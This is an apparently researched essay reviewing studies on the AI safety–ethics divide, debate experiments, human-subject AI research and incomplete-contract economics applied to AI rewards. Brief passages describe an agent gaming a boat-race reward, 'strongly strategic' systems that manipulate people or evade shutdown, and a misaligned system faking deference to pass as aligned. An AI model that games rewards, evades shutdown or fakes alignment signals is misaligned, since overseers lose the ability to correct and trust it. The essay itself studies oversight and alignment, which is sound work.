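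Nearly all of these authors publish at computer science conferences, and a third of the papers come from conferences on language processing. Roytburg and Miller excluded journals and preprints, so a sociologist who studies AI companies and publishes in the *American Sociological Review* would not appear. The study mostly measures the separation between two groups of computer scientists who write about different sets of harms.

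### Whether the papers discuss the other field

People can learn from a field without writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such learning in the papers themselves, in a study they posted in March 2026 and revised in October. Their revised collection has 3,555 papers. About half are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018, and the rest are safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

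They sorted the papers by how directly the authors engage with the tensions between safety and ethics, and by whether they integrate the two. This produces four modes. In radical confrontation, authors mainly try to discredit the other side. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge it but pursue a separate agenda. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements and looking for problems to work on together. Everything else is disengagement, which accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The counts for the other 163 papers follow from the percentages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh publish:

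| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |

Ethics researchers wrote four-fifths of the confrontational papers, but this does not show that they are more hostile than safety researchers, who may attack their critics just as often outside the papers studied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, and several of the safety community's complaints in Bristow and colleagues' account come from blogs and forums. Open disagreement was rare even in the 163 papers. Of 1,254 passages coded for the author's stance on a risk or a remedy, 71% endorsed it, 26% qualified it and only 1.4% contested it.

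When authors do engage with the other field, they tend to discuss values, such as what an AI system should aim for (often called value alignment) and who should govern it. They seldom discuss engineering. Research on robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile, almost never combines the two fields. Within single topics, authors may also adopt the other field's concerns more readily than its methods, but the evidence is weak. In the three engaged modes, 42% to 50% of papers treated discrimination or toxic output as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Yet only 18% to 25% offered methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These differences were not statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons.

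The lack of contact can matter. Weidinger and colleagues, in one of the collection's papers, warn that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias their predictions against marginalised groups. An engineer who measured only toxicity would record an improvement and miss the bias. In other cases, researchers repeat each other's work. Researchers in both fields argue that tests of AI systems lack construct validity, meaning that the tests do not measure what people claim. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks do not define what they are meant to measure. Two safety researchers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might be detecting something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. A shared method for checking construct validity would serve both fields.

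### How far to trust the 95.4%

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the papers into modes, and human readers checked a sample of 272. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the right measure here because the engaged modes are so rare. If two readers each marked 5% of papers as engaged at random, they would still agree on about 90% of all papers.

Before seeing the judge's reasons, the human readers agreed with it only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After reading its reasons, they reached 0.68 and 0.62. Some of this increase may be genuine, because a tired reader can miss a sentence that the judge then points out. But language models also write plausible reasons for wrong answers, and an unsure reader may accept them. The later figures could reflect either effect, so the earlier ones are better evidence of how well the judge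 works. To find out how much of the change was persuasion, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could show some readers a well-written argument for the opposite verdict and see how many accept it.

Errors of this size would hardly affect the main finding. If 5% of the papers that the judge called disengaged really belong in another mode, the disengaged share would fall only to about 91%. But the number of engaged papers would more than double, rising by about 170, and the pattern in the table might look quite different. The overall rarity of engagement is therefore much safer to quote than the imbalance in confrontation.

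Even if the 95.4% figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret without comparable figures for other pairs of specialties. Most labour economics papers probably do not discuss international trade either, and this is not usually considered a divide. The simplest check would be to run the same judge on pairs of subjects with no history of conflict, such as privacy and hate speech. If 96% of privacy papers did not engage with hate speech, the result for safety and ethics would be ordinary, but if only 70% did not, the wider gap between safety and ethics would need explaining.

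It would also help to count only the papers where there was a reason to engage with the other field. Suppose that a fifth of the collection, 711 papers, contain a claim that the other field could have checked (the fraction is invented). If all 163 papers that engaged are among them, the share rises from 4.6% to 23%, which might still be too low.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields. That description probably doesn't fit most of the 3,392 papers, since many subjects give an author no reason to mention the other field. Disengaged papers can still cover the other field's subjects without taking up the dispute. In the study's topic classification, 28% of the categories for disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those for disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list.

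### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues reject the question that both studies ask, arguing that the two camps are stereotypes and that people disagree about AI along many lines at once. Researchers differ over whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy and whether publishing a model's weights is dangerous. Someone who expects rapid progress, fears the companies more than the machines and favours open models would fit neither stereotype. Some participants, such as accelerationists and security professionals, belong to neither camp.

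The data give this some support, since half of the authors with more than one paper in Roytburg and Miller's network were mixed. A study with only two labels will always find two groups, and its results will depend on how it treats everyone in between. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assume two fields for convenience. They also exclude work labelled sociotechnical AI safety, which tries to bring social science into the field. Its authors are the most likely to engage with both sides, so leaving them out probably raises the disengaged share a little. The fields may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warn that this could partly reflect AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar.

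Even an inaccurate stereotype can change what people do. A doctoral student who believes there are two camps may think she has to join one, and may then avoid the conferences and co-authors of the other. Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes will become self-fulfilling in this way. Among other remedies, they suggest that researchers say publicly when they agree with the other side. Roytburg and Miller put more faith in shared benchmarks and joint venues, such as the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where they presented their own study.

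Bristow and colleagues are less convincing when they say that progress in one field is likely to be progress in the other. The example of toxic speech shows that a gain for one can be a loss for the other. Their list of common ground is also rather abstract. Nearly everyone in both fields wants strong regulation, but that agreement may not last once a regulator has to decide whether its first twenty inspectors should look for biological weapons or for biased hiring software.

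Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise the possibility that some of the tension between safety and ethics comes from researchers' different training rather than from disagreement about values. An engineer and a sociologist who cared equally about both kinds of harm might still dismiss each other's evidence. Neither study can test this, because neither recorded what the researchers it covered had trained in. A test would require finding out how many social scientists work in each field and what they do there.

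## Social scientists in AI safety, from the 2019 appeal to the 2026 survey

In February 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an appeal for help with alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. They argued that some alignment methods would work only if people reasoned well enough, and that machine learning researchers lacked the background to find out whether people did. Researchers have since run several of the experiments Irving and Askell had in mind, but few social scientists have found jobs doing this work.

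### Methods that learn from human judgement

Irving and Askell started from the difficulty of writing human values down as rules. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which of two actions is better, train a model to predict the answers, and train the AI system to do what that model scores highly. Only technical problems would remain if people always answered accurately, but people have biases, lack expert knowledge and can follow only so much reasoning. Few could say whether a particular injury was medical malpractice, for example, because the answer may depend on details of both medicine and law. The quality of an answer also depends on how the developer asks, and developers can find the best way of asking only by testing several on real people.

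One candidate was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system learns to say whatever wins. In Irving and Askell's example, a travel assistant has to choose between Alaska and Bali. One side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who knew neither fact, can now make a better choice. The method relies on the hypothesis that when both sides argue as well as possible, the most convincing answer is a true one.

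The 2018 paper supports this with an analogy to complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The judge in the analogy is an algorithm that checks each step correctly. Human judges make mistakes, and Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. A judge who drops a prejudice once somebody points it out would reach better verdicts, while one who likes to hear it confirmed would teach the AI systems to confirm it. They guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they did not know which side most people fall on.

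### People in the machines' part

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore proposed replacing both machines with people, so that two human debaters, one of them lying, would argue before a human judge. They adapted this from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human–computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The experiment would need no machine learning, and anyone with solid training in experimental social science could run it.

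The experiment would still be hard to design. The experimenter has to know the right answer without the judge knowing it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some of the facts. The debater who is lying must not reveal it through tone of voice or hesitation. Some of these conditions conflict, since a physicist who knows enough to debate a hard question may have had little practice at lying about physics.

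Irving and Askell described two prototypes. In the first, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. They could draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, and each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to disprove them. But the judge could also win unfairly by asking each side to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast, though a trained AI system might not.

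The second prototype used experts in theoretical computer science and lay judges. In one debate, the judges believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater could not tell. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers could solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who read the transcript identified the liar. Irving and Askell warned against treating either debate as real data, but the failure in the first is the kind their argument predicts, since it came from the judges' misunderstanding and would have happened even if the debaters had known more.

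Irving and Askell hoped that some people would be "superjudges", like the amateur superforecasters who predict world events better than many professionals. They also wanted to know whether training makes people better judges, whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, and whether groups judge better than individuals. They worried most that an experiment would make debate look safer than it is. If the human liars were bad at lying, honest debaters would win in the experiment but might lose against a machine.

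The appeal named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. It did not name sociology. The omission fits Irving and Askell's framing, which dealt mainly with aligning a system with one individual's values and left groups for later. An experiment with two debaters and a judge would not include an organisation that overrules its judges or pays them by the verdict.

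Irving and Askell admitted that their lack of experience outside machine learning kept them from specifying all the experiments they needed. On the same day, their employer, OpenAI, said in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. Several OpenAI researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting regularly with the people they had met there.

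### The debate experiments

OpenAI continued the work for at least the rest of that year. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a team called "Reflection-Humans", which spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. Irving was one of its four main researchers.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) claims to provide the first empirical evidence that debate works as an oversight method on a realistic task. The experimenters hired half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the research. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, but they could show the judge certified quotations from it. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant", who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who guessed would be right half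 the time in either setup, according to the talk. Judges did significantly better after debates than after consultations, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The experiment covered only one kind of task.

Researchers have since tried to replace the human judge as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a source of training rewards, with weaker AI models as judges. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. If weak models could judge debates as well as people, the field would have less need for experiments on human judges.

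The newest human experiment suggests that they cannot. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate (38 of 92 judgements) to 57.6% after it (53 of 92; p = 0.028). The study is small, and more than two in five judgements were still wrong after the debate. According to the abstract, the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for this increase is 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for it. Whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another was among the questions Irving and Askell most wanted answered, because developers would use debate on questions whose answers nobody can check.

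### How many jobs the appeal meant

*Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2019 appeal did not mean AI safety had work for social scientists in general, though its title could easily suggest so. The post's author, whom the commenters call Vael, had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants and had worked with computer scientists at Berkeley. This was almost exactly the background the appeal required, and Vael estimated that it led to between zero and two jobs a year. OpenAI and Ought, a research organisation that used teams of people to imitate another alignment method, had been hiring in 2019, but when Vael wrote, the only opening was one job at DeepMind. There was no comparable job for an economist with a master's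 degree and no programming experience.

The post also relays an applicant's account of DeepMind's early interviews, which covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research with human subjects. This is a single secondhand account, but if the practice is common, firms that want experimenters will reject good ones before asking about experiments, much as Veblen's owners hired engineers for their accounting skills.

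Vael also had a personal reason for pessimism. People who study psychology usually want to understand people, and an experiment in which humans imitate a machine training method did not sound fun to Vael. If many psychologists feel this way, higher pay and more vacancies would attract fewer of them than Irving and Askell hoped.

A reviewer raised Vael's favourite objection to the post, that it "conflates job security with true demand". The field might need a hundred social scientists even if nobody would pay for them. One commenter thought the field could usefully employ more than 5,000 over 30 years. Another, with a background in computing and law, had worked with sociologists on AI safety projects for the British government and found them "massively useful", but could not say whether they had a place in purely technical research. Vael's count of vacancies is firmer evidence than these opinions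 on the narrower question of how many jobs are available. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate needs that count, but a funder deciding whether to create posts should care more about what the extra researchers would find out.

### Two experiments from 2026

Human research means collecting data directly from people, by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork. Two large studies from 2026 show what it can add to tests that involve only models.

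Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

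The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

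The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with the models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them (p = 0.059). In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against very large effects from models of that date, but it does not prove that they were useless to beginners.

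The trial also tested the construct validity of biology benchmarks. The same models had scored very well on written tests about viruses and laboratory protocols, and readers often took those scores to predict how much a model would help a novice. But experts had written the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a bad answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Some novices may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both explanations could be true, and a benchmark could not have revealed either.

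*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them former world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and a model raised them by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations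 was undetectable.

These findings matter for the 2019 proposal to use people in place of AI debaters. The human debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. So people may be a reasonable substitute for AI debaters only when the AI's speed and length are strictly limited. Irving and Askell had asked whether restrictions on debaters would make them easier to judge, and a word limit now looks like an obvious restriction to try.

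The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. This is a bad sign for human judges, although these conversations had no second debater, whose purpose is to challenge false claims. An obvious next experiment would add an opponent and see whether accuracy starts to matter.

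Neither paper states its authors' disciplines, only where they work. Of the laboratory trial's twelve authors, ten were at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one was at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was independent. Experts on biosecurity, virology and national security advised them. The persuasion study's authors came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The methods are easier to trace. The trial follows CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, and the persuasion study treats its subject as political communication. Each team included someone who knew how to run a large experiment on people, whatever their formal training.

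### What 93 researchers said

To find out why such studies are rare, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly among attendees of the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Among the survey respondents, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethical theory). About 71% were in academia, and only seven people worked in industry. The governance group combined policy, law and economics, and the sociotechnical group combined psychology, human–computer interaction and other social science. The published comparisons therefore cannot show how economists differ from lawyers, or sociologists from psychologists.

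Respondents rated, on scales from 0 to 4, how often they did various kinds of human research and how far they would incorporate it in their work. The second rating was higher on average in every group and for every kind of research. Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers value human research more than they practise it. Respondents preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, but showed no significant preference between numerical data and interviews, or between experiments and observation.

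This gap between practice and aspiration has its own construct validity problem, because the two questions used different scales. Respondents answered the practice question on a scale from "never" to "always" and the aspiration question on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", with a note asking how useful the methods would be if incorporated. A researcher who runs a user study in the only one of her three projects that needs it might truthfully answer "sometimes" and "definitely". Her answers would record a large gap, although she already does all the human research she wants to do. The aspiration question also left out what respondents would have to give up. A better version would ask which current project they would drop to make room.

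The survey also described four harms and asked how useful several methods would be for dealing with each, some of which involved people and some of which did not. Bo and colleagues modelled the difference between the two kinds of rating, so that a positive number means a preference for human methods. For sociotechnical researchers considering a serious harm that is already happening, the estimate was 0.74. It fell by 0.38 for a less serious harm, by 0.33 for a future one and by 0.32 when the respondent was a technical researcher. If these effects simply add up, the model predicts the following preferences:

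| Harm | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring (serious, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Programmers losing their skills (less serious, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of languages (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers therefore preferred human methods for the most pressing harm and were nearly indifferent about two of the others. Bo and colleagues say that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" these methods. The data show only that they value them less than sociotechnical researchers do, and it is equally possible that the sociotechnical group overvalues its own speciality. The harms also differ in more than seriousness and timing. For extinction, one of the human methods was to interview teams about worrying behaviour in powerful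 systems they had deployed. A researcher could think this a weak way to prevent extinction and still value interviews in general.

### Good reasons to doubt human studies

Some interviewees objected to the quality of existing research. A manager at a non-profit called existing trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. A philosopher objected to how studies measure trust in AI, which is another complaint about construct validity. A technical researcher in industry made the same complaint about benchmarks, calling scores from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Adding people to a study will not help if the study still measures the wrong thing, and Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include participants mainly to make their work look valid.

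The slowness of trials is harder to fix. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Two new models came out during the trial, and the participants got access to both. The published estimate therefore describes a mixture of models, most of which a determined attacker would no longer choose. Benchmarks have an advantage here because a laboratory can run one on a new model in an afternoon.

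Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that "the algorithms may change; humans will not." That is only partly right, since people get better at using language models with practice, as Hong and colleagues note. But some results should outlast the models that produced them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims had the same relation to persuasion for human persuaders as for AI models. A finding that one debate structure works better than another might also hold for different debaters, as Irving and Askell hoped. It makes sense to use slow human studies for such questions and faster tests to rank current models.

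### What kept researchers from studying people

Bo and colleagues also asked how severely various obstacles had affected respondents' ability to do human research, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a very large one):

| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
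| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubts about fit with the research goal | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Preference for leaving it to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Concern about publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concern about career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The four highest ratings all concern access. One researcher interviewed had a complete plan for a neuroscience study of people using AI, but the study would have cost about $300,000 and a major grant had fallen through. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000.

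Career concerns came last, which is surprising given what some interviewees said. One student's mentors opposed work with human subjects. Another student's adviser cared about benchmarks, so the student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A third, in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would see them as women's work and stop taking her seriously as a theorist.

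The averages and the interviews can both be accurate. An average of 0.93 could mean that nearly everyone is slightly worried, or that 23% of respondents chose 4 and everybody else chose 0. The second pattern would not be surprising, because students depend on one or two senior people. The questionnaire also combined advisers and collaborators in a single item, which scored 1.7. A student whose adviser forbade a user study might well have reported this there rather than under careers. A survey of people at a conference also misses anyone who has already left the field because of such pressure. The interviewees, however, had volunteered, and most had some experience of human research, so their stories cannot show how common these conflicts are.

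Taken at face value, the survey supports lack of access over the other three explanations. The evidence for disregard is weak. Technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated doubts about robustness or usefulness at 1.1, and technical researchers rated human methods above the alternatives for the most pressing harm. A few interviewees expressed something like disregard. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people most sceptical of human research were probably the least likely to take part, and infer that the true differences between disciplines are larger than the ones they measured. By the same reasoning, disregard is probably more common than their ratings suggest.

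The survey provides the least evidence about trained incapacity. Technical researchers were much less sure than sociotechnical researchers how to carry out a human study (1.9 against 0.87), but this was ordinary ignorance that they were aware of. Most respondents could see the value of human methods when the questionnaire listed them beside computational ones, but they might not have thought of those methods unprompted. Bo and colleagues could have tested this by describing each harm and asking respondents how they would study it before listing any methods.

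Lack of time, the highest-rated obstacle, is also the hardest to classify. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of human subjects and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work would produce a good result. He had the time to study people but would have had less to show for it. The same applies to money. At the prices the interviewees quoted, $300,000 would pay for one human study or the running costs of 300 computational papers. A researcher who received that sum would have access to participants, but if her employer judged her by the number of papers she published, she would still have reason to write another benchmark paper.

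## Economics: incomplete contracts, incentives and forecasts of growth

An employer who rewards staff for the number of papers they write will get more papers, perhaps at the expense of work that is harder to count. Economists have long studied contracts of this kind, and in 2018 a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics applied this research to AI systems. Economists and AI specialists disagree more about how much AI will raise economic growth, although less than the most outspoken people on each side suggest.

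### Why a reward is like a contract

Economists would call the employer a principal and the researcher an agent. The principal-agent problem arises when one person acts on another's behalf but has different interests, and knows or does things the other cannot see. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but in practice nobody can write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

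The example of the peas comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which argues that reward functions have the same defect as contracts. A reward function is the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

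Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw parallels between the reasons for gaps in contracts and in AI rewards. People who draft contracts or design rewards cannot think of everything. A court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify, and a designer cannot use a reward that no known technique can teach. Some gaps are deliberate. Two firms may leave a point open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and a developer may release a system with a rough reward and revise it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that bad rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists do with contracts.

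### The teacher's bonus

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The principal may therefore do better to offer a weaker reward for the measured tasks, and sometimes none. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects creative problem-solving.

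In an invented example, a teacher on a fixed salary spends ten hours a week on test practice and ten on problem-solving, because she cares about both. The school introduces a bonus for test scores. She does one more hour of test practice a week for every £10 that an hour of it earns her. Each extra hour tires her enough that she drops half an hour of problem-solving. She would need £5 to compensate her for the strain of one extra hour, £20 for two and £80 for four. An hour of test practice is worth £40 to her pupils. The net gain in the table is the change in value to the pupils minus the strain on the teacher. The bonus cancels out, since the school loses what the teacher gains.

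| Bonus per hour of test practice | Hours of test practice | Hours of problem-solving | Net gain if problem-solving is worth £60 an hour | Net gain if it is worth £100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | 10 | £0 | £0 |
| £10 | 11 | 9.5 | £5 | −£15 |
| £20 | 12 | 9 | £0 | −£40 |
| £40 | 14 | 8 | −£40 | −£120 |

A bonus of £40 has the worst result in both columns, even though it equals the value of test practice to the teacher's pupils. The best bonus is the value of the measured task minus the value of whatever it displaces. If problem-solving is worth £60 an hour, the best bonus is £40 − £30 = £10. If it is worth £100 an hour, each extra hour of test practice gains £40 and loses £50, so the school should pay no bonus.

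Software does not get tired, so the strain drops out of this calculation for an AI system. The £40 bonus would then produce a gain of £40 in the first case, but still a loss of £40 in the second, because the displacement remains. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Rewarding the car for arriving quickly is easy, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. If the reward for speed is too strong, the car may stop cooperating. Chatbots may have a similar problem. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about persuasion, a developer who rewarded a chatbot for being persuasive might well make it produce more claims and be less accurate.

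The remedy is harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis. A flat salary works for the teacher because she already cares about her pupils. An untrained AI system has no such motivation, and without a reward it learns neither task. Language models are a partial exception, since they can do a great deal before developers start to reward them. During this later training, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the effect of any one reward much as a smaller bonus would.

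### What an AI system does not share with an employee

An employee has her own preferences before she signs a contract. She can refuse it, so the employer has to offer enough to persuade her, and the employer can sue her if she breaks it. An AI system gets its goal from its designer and does not bargain over it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that this seems a critical difference, because in principle the designer and the system share the same goal. They come into conflict once the designer has trained the system on a reward that differs from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it only pursues its own reward at people's expense, and "strongly strategic" if it would manipulate people or evade shutdown to protect that reward.

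Some of the economists' solutions depend on the agent having money and interests of her own. A principal can sometimes solve the whole problem by selling the business to the agent, who then bears the consequences of her decisions. An AI system cannot buy anything, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reinterpret the sale as giving the system a broader reward. A program that tags photographs might also be scored on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. They think Google's program would have scored worse on such measures when it tagged Black people as gorillas.

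This would align the program with Google, but not necessarily with the public. Like the company in the hypothetical release decision, an AI system rewarded with a company's profits would have too little reason to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed other people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that a corporation is an artificial agent, but they don't pursue the point here.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on hiring showed that if education is harder for less able applicants, employers can use it to identify the able ones, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Similarly, an AI system whose goals match its designer's loses little when a person overrules it, so its willingness to ask for human input might be a sign that it is aligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned system could fake this sign by asking constantly about choices where its goals already match people's,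 but not about others.

They think the most valuable lesson is that courts and customs fill the gaps in contracts, which economists had to learn from legal scholars and sociologists. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. She walks round it, although the contract does not mention vases. She knows that her employer could dismiss her or charge her for breaking it, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward lacks these reasons to avoid the vase, so it knocks the vase over.

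Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can work out what a community would expect in a new situation, because a list of norms would be as impossible to complete as the contract. For example, people would not mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless perhaps the vase were sacred to those patients. Language models have made this part of the problem easier since 2018, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect and can usually explain why one should not break a vase. But the worker also has reasons to act on what she knows, whereas a model that can describe a norm may still break it if its training rewarded moving the boxes.

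### How far the idea has travelled

This idea crossed between fields partly because Gillian Hadfield already worked in several. She held posts in both law and economics at the University of Southern California and had been combining economic and legal accounts of contracts since 1990. Her co-author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Some later work on AI takes up the analogy. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) discusses it at length, comparing incomplete contracts to misspecified rewards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the 2018 paper, along with work on game theory and a study of how much people would pay for a year of healthy life. Two papers are too few to show how common such borrowing is in alignment research. Citations are also weak evidence of it, since an author can mention that rewards resemble contracts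 without changing how they design a reward. A better measure would be the number of papers that use a result from contract theory, such as the one about the teacher, to decide what to reward.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first without conditions and then assuming that AI progresses slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

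| Median forecast for the United States | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050, with rapid AI progress | 45% | 40% |
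| Median household income, 2050, with rapid AI progress | $100,000 | $95,000 |

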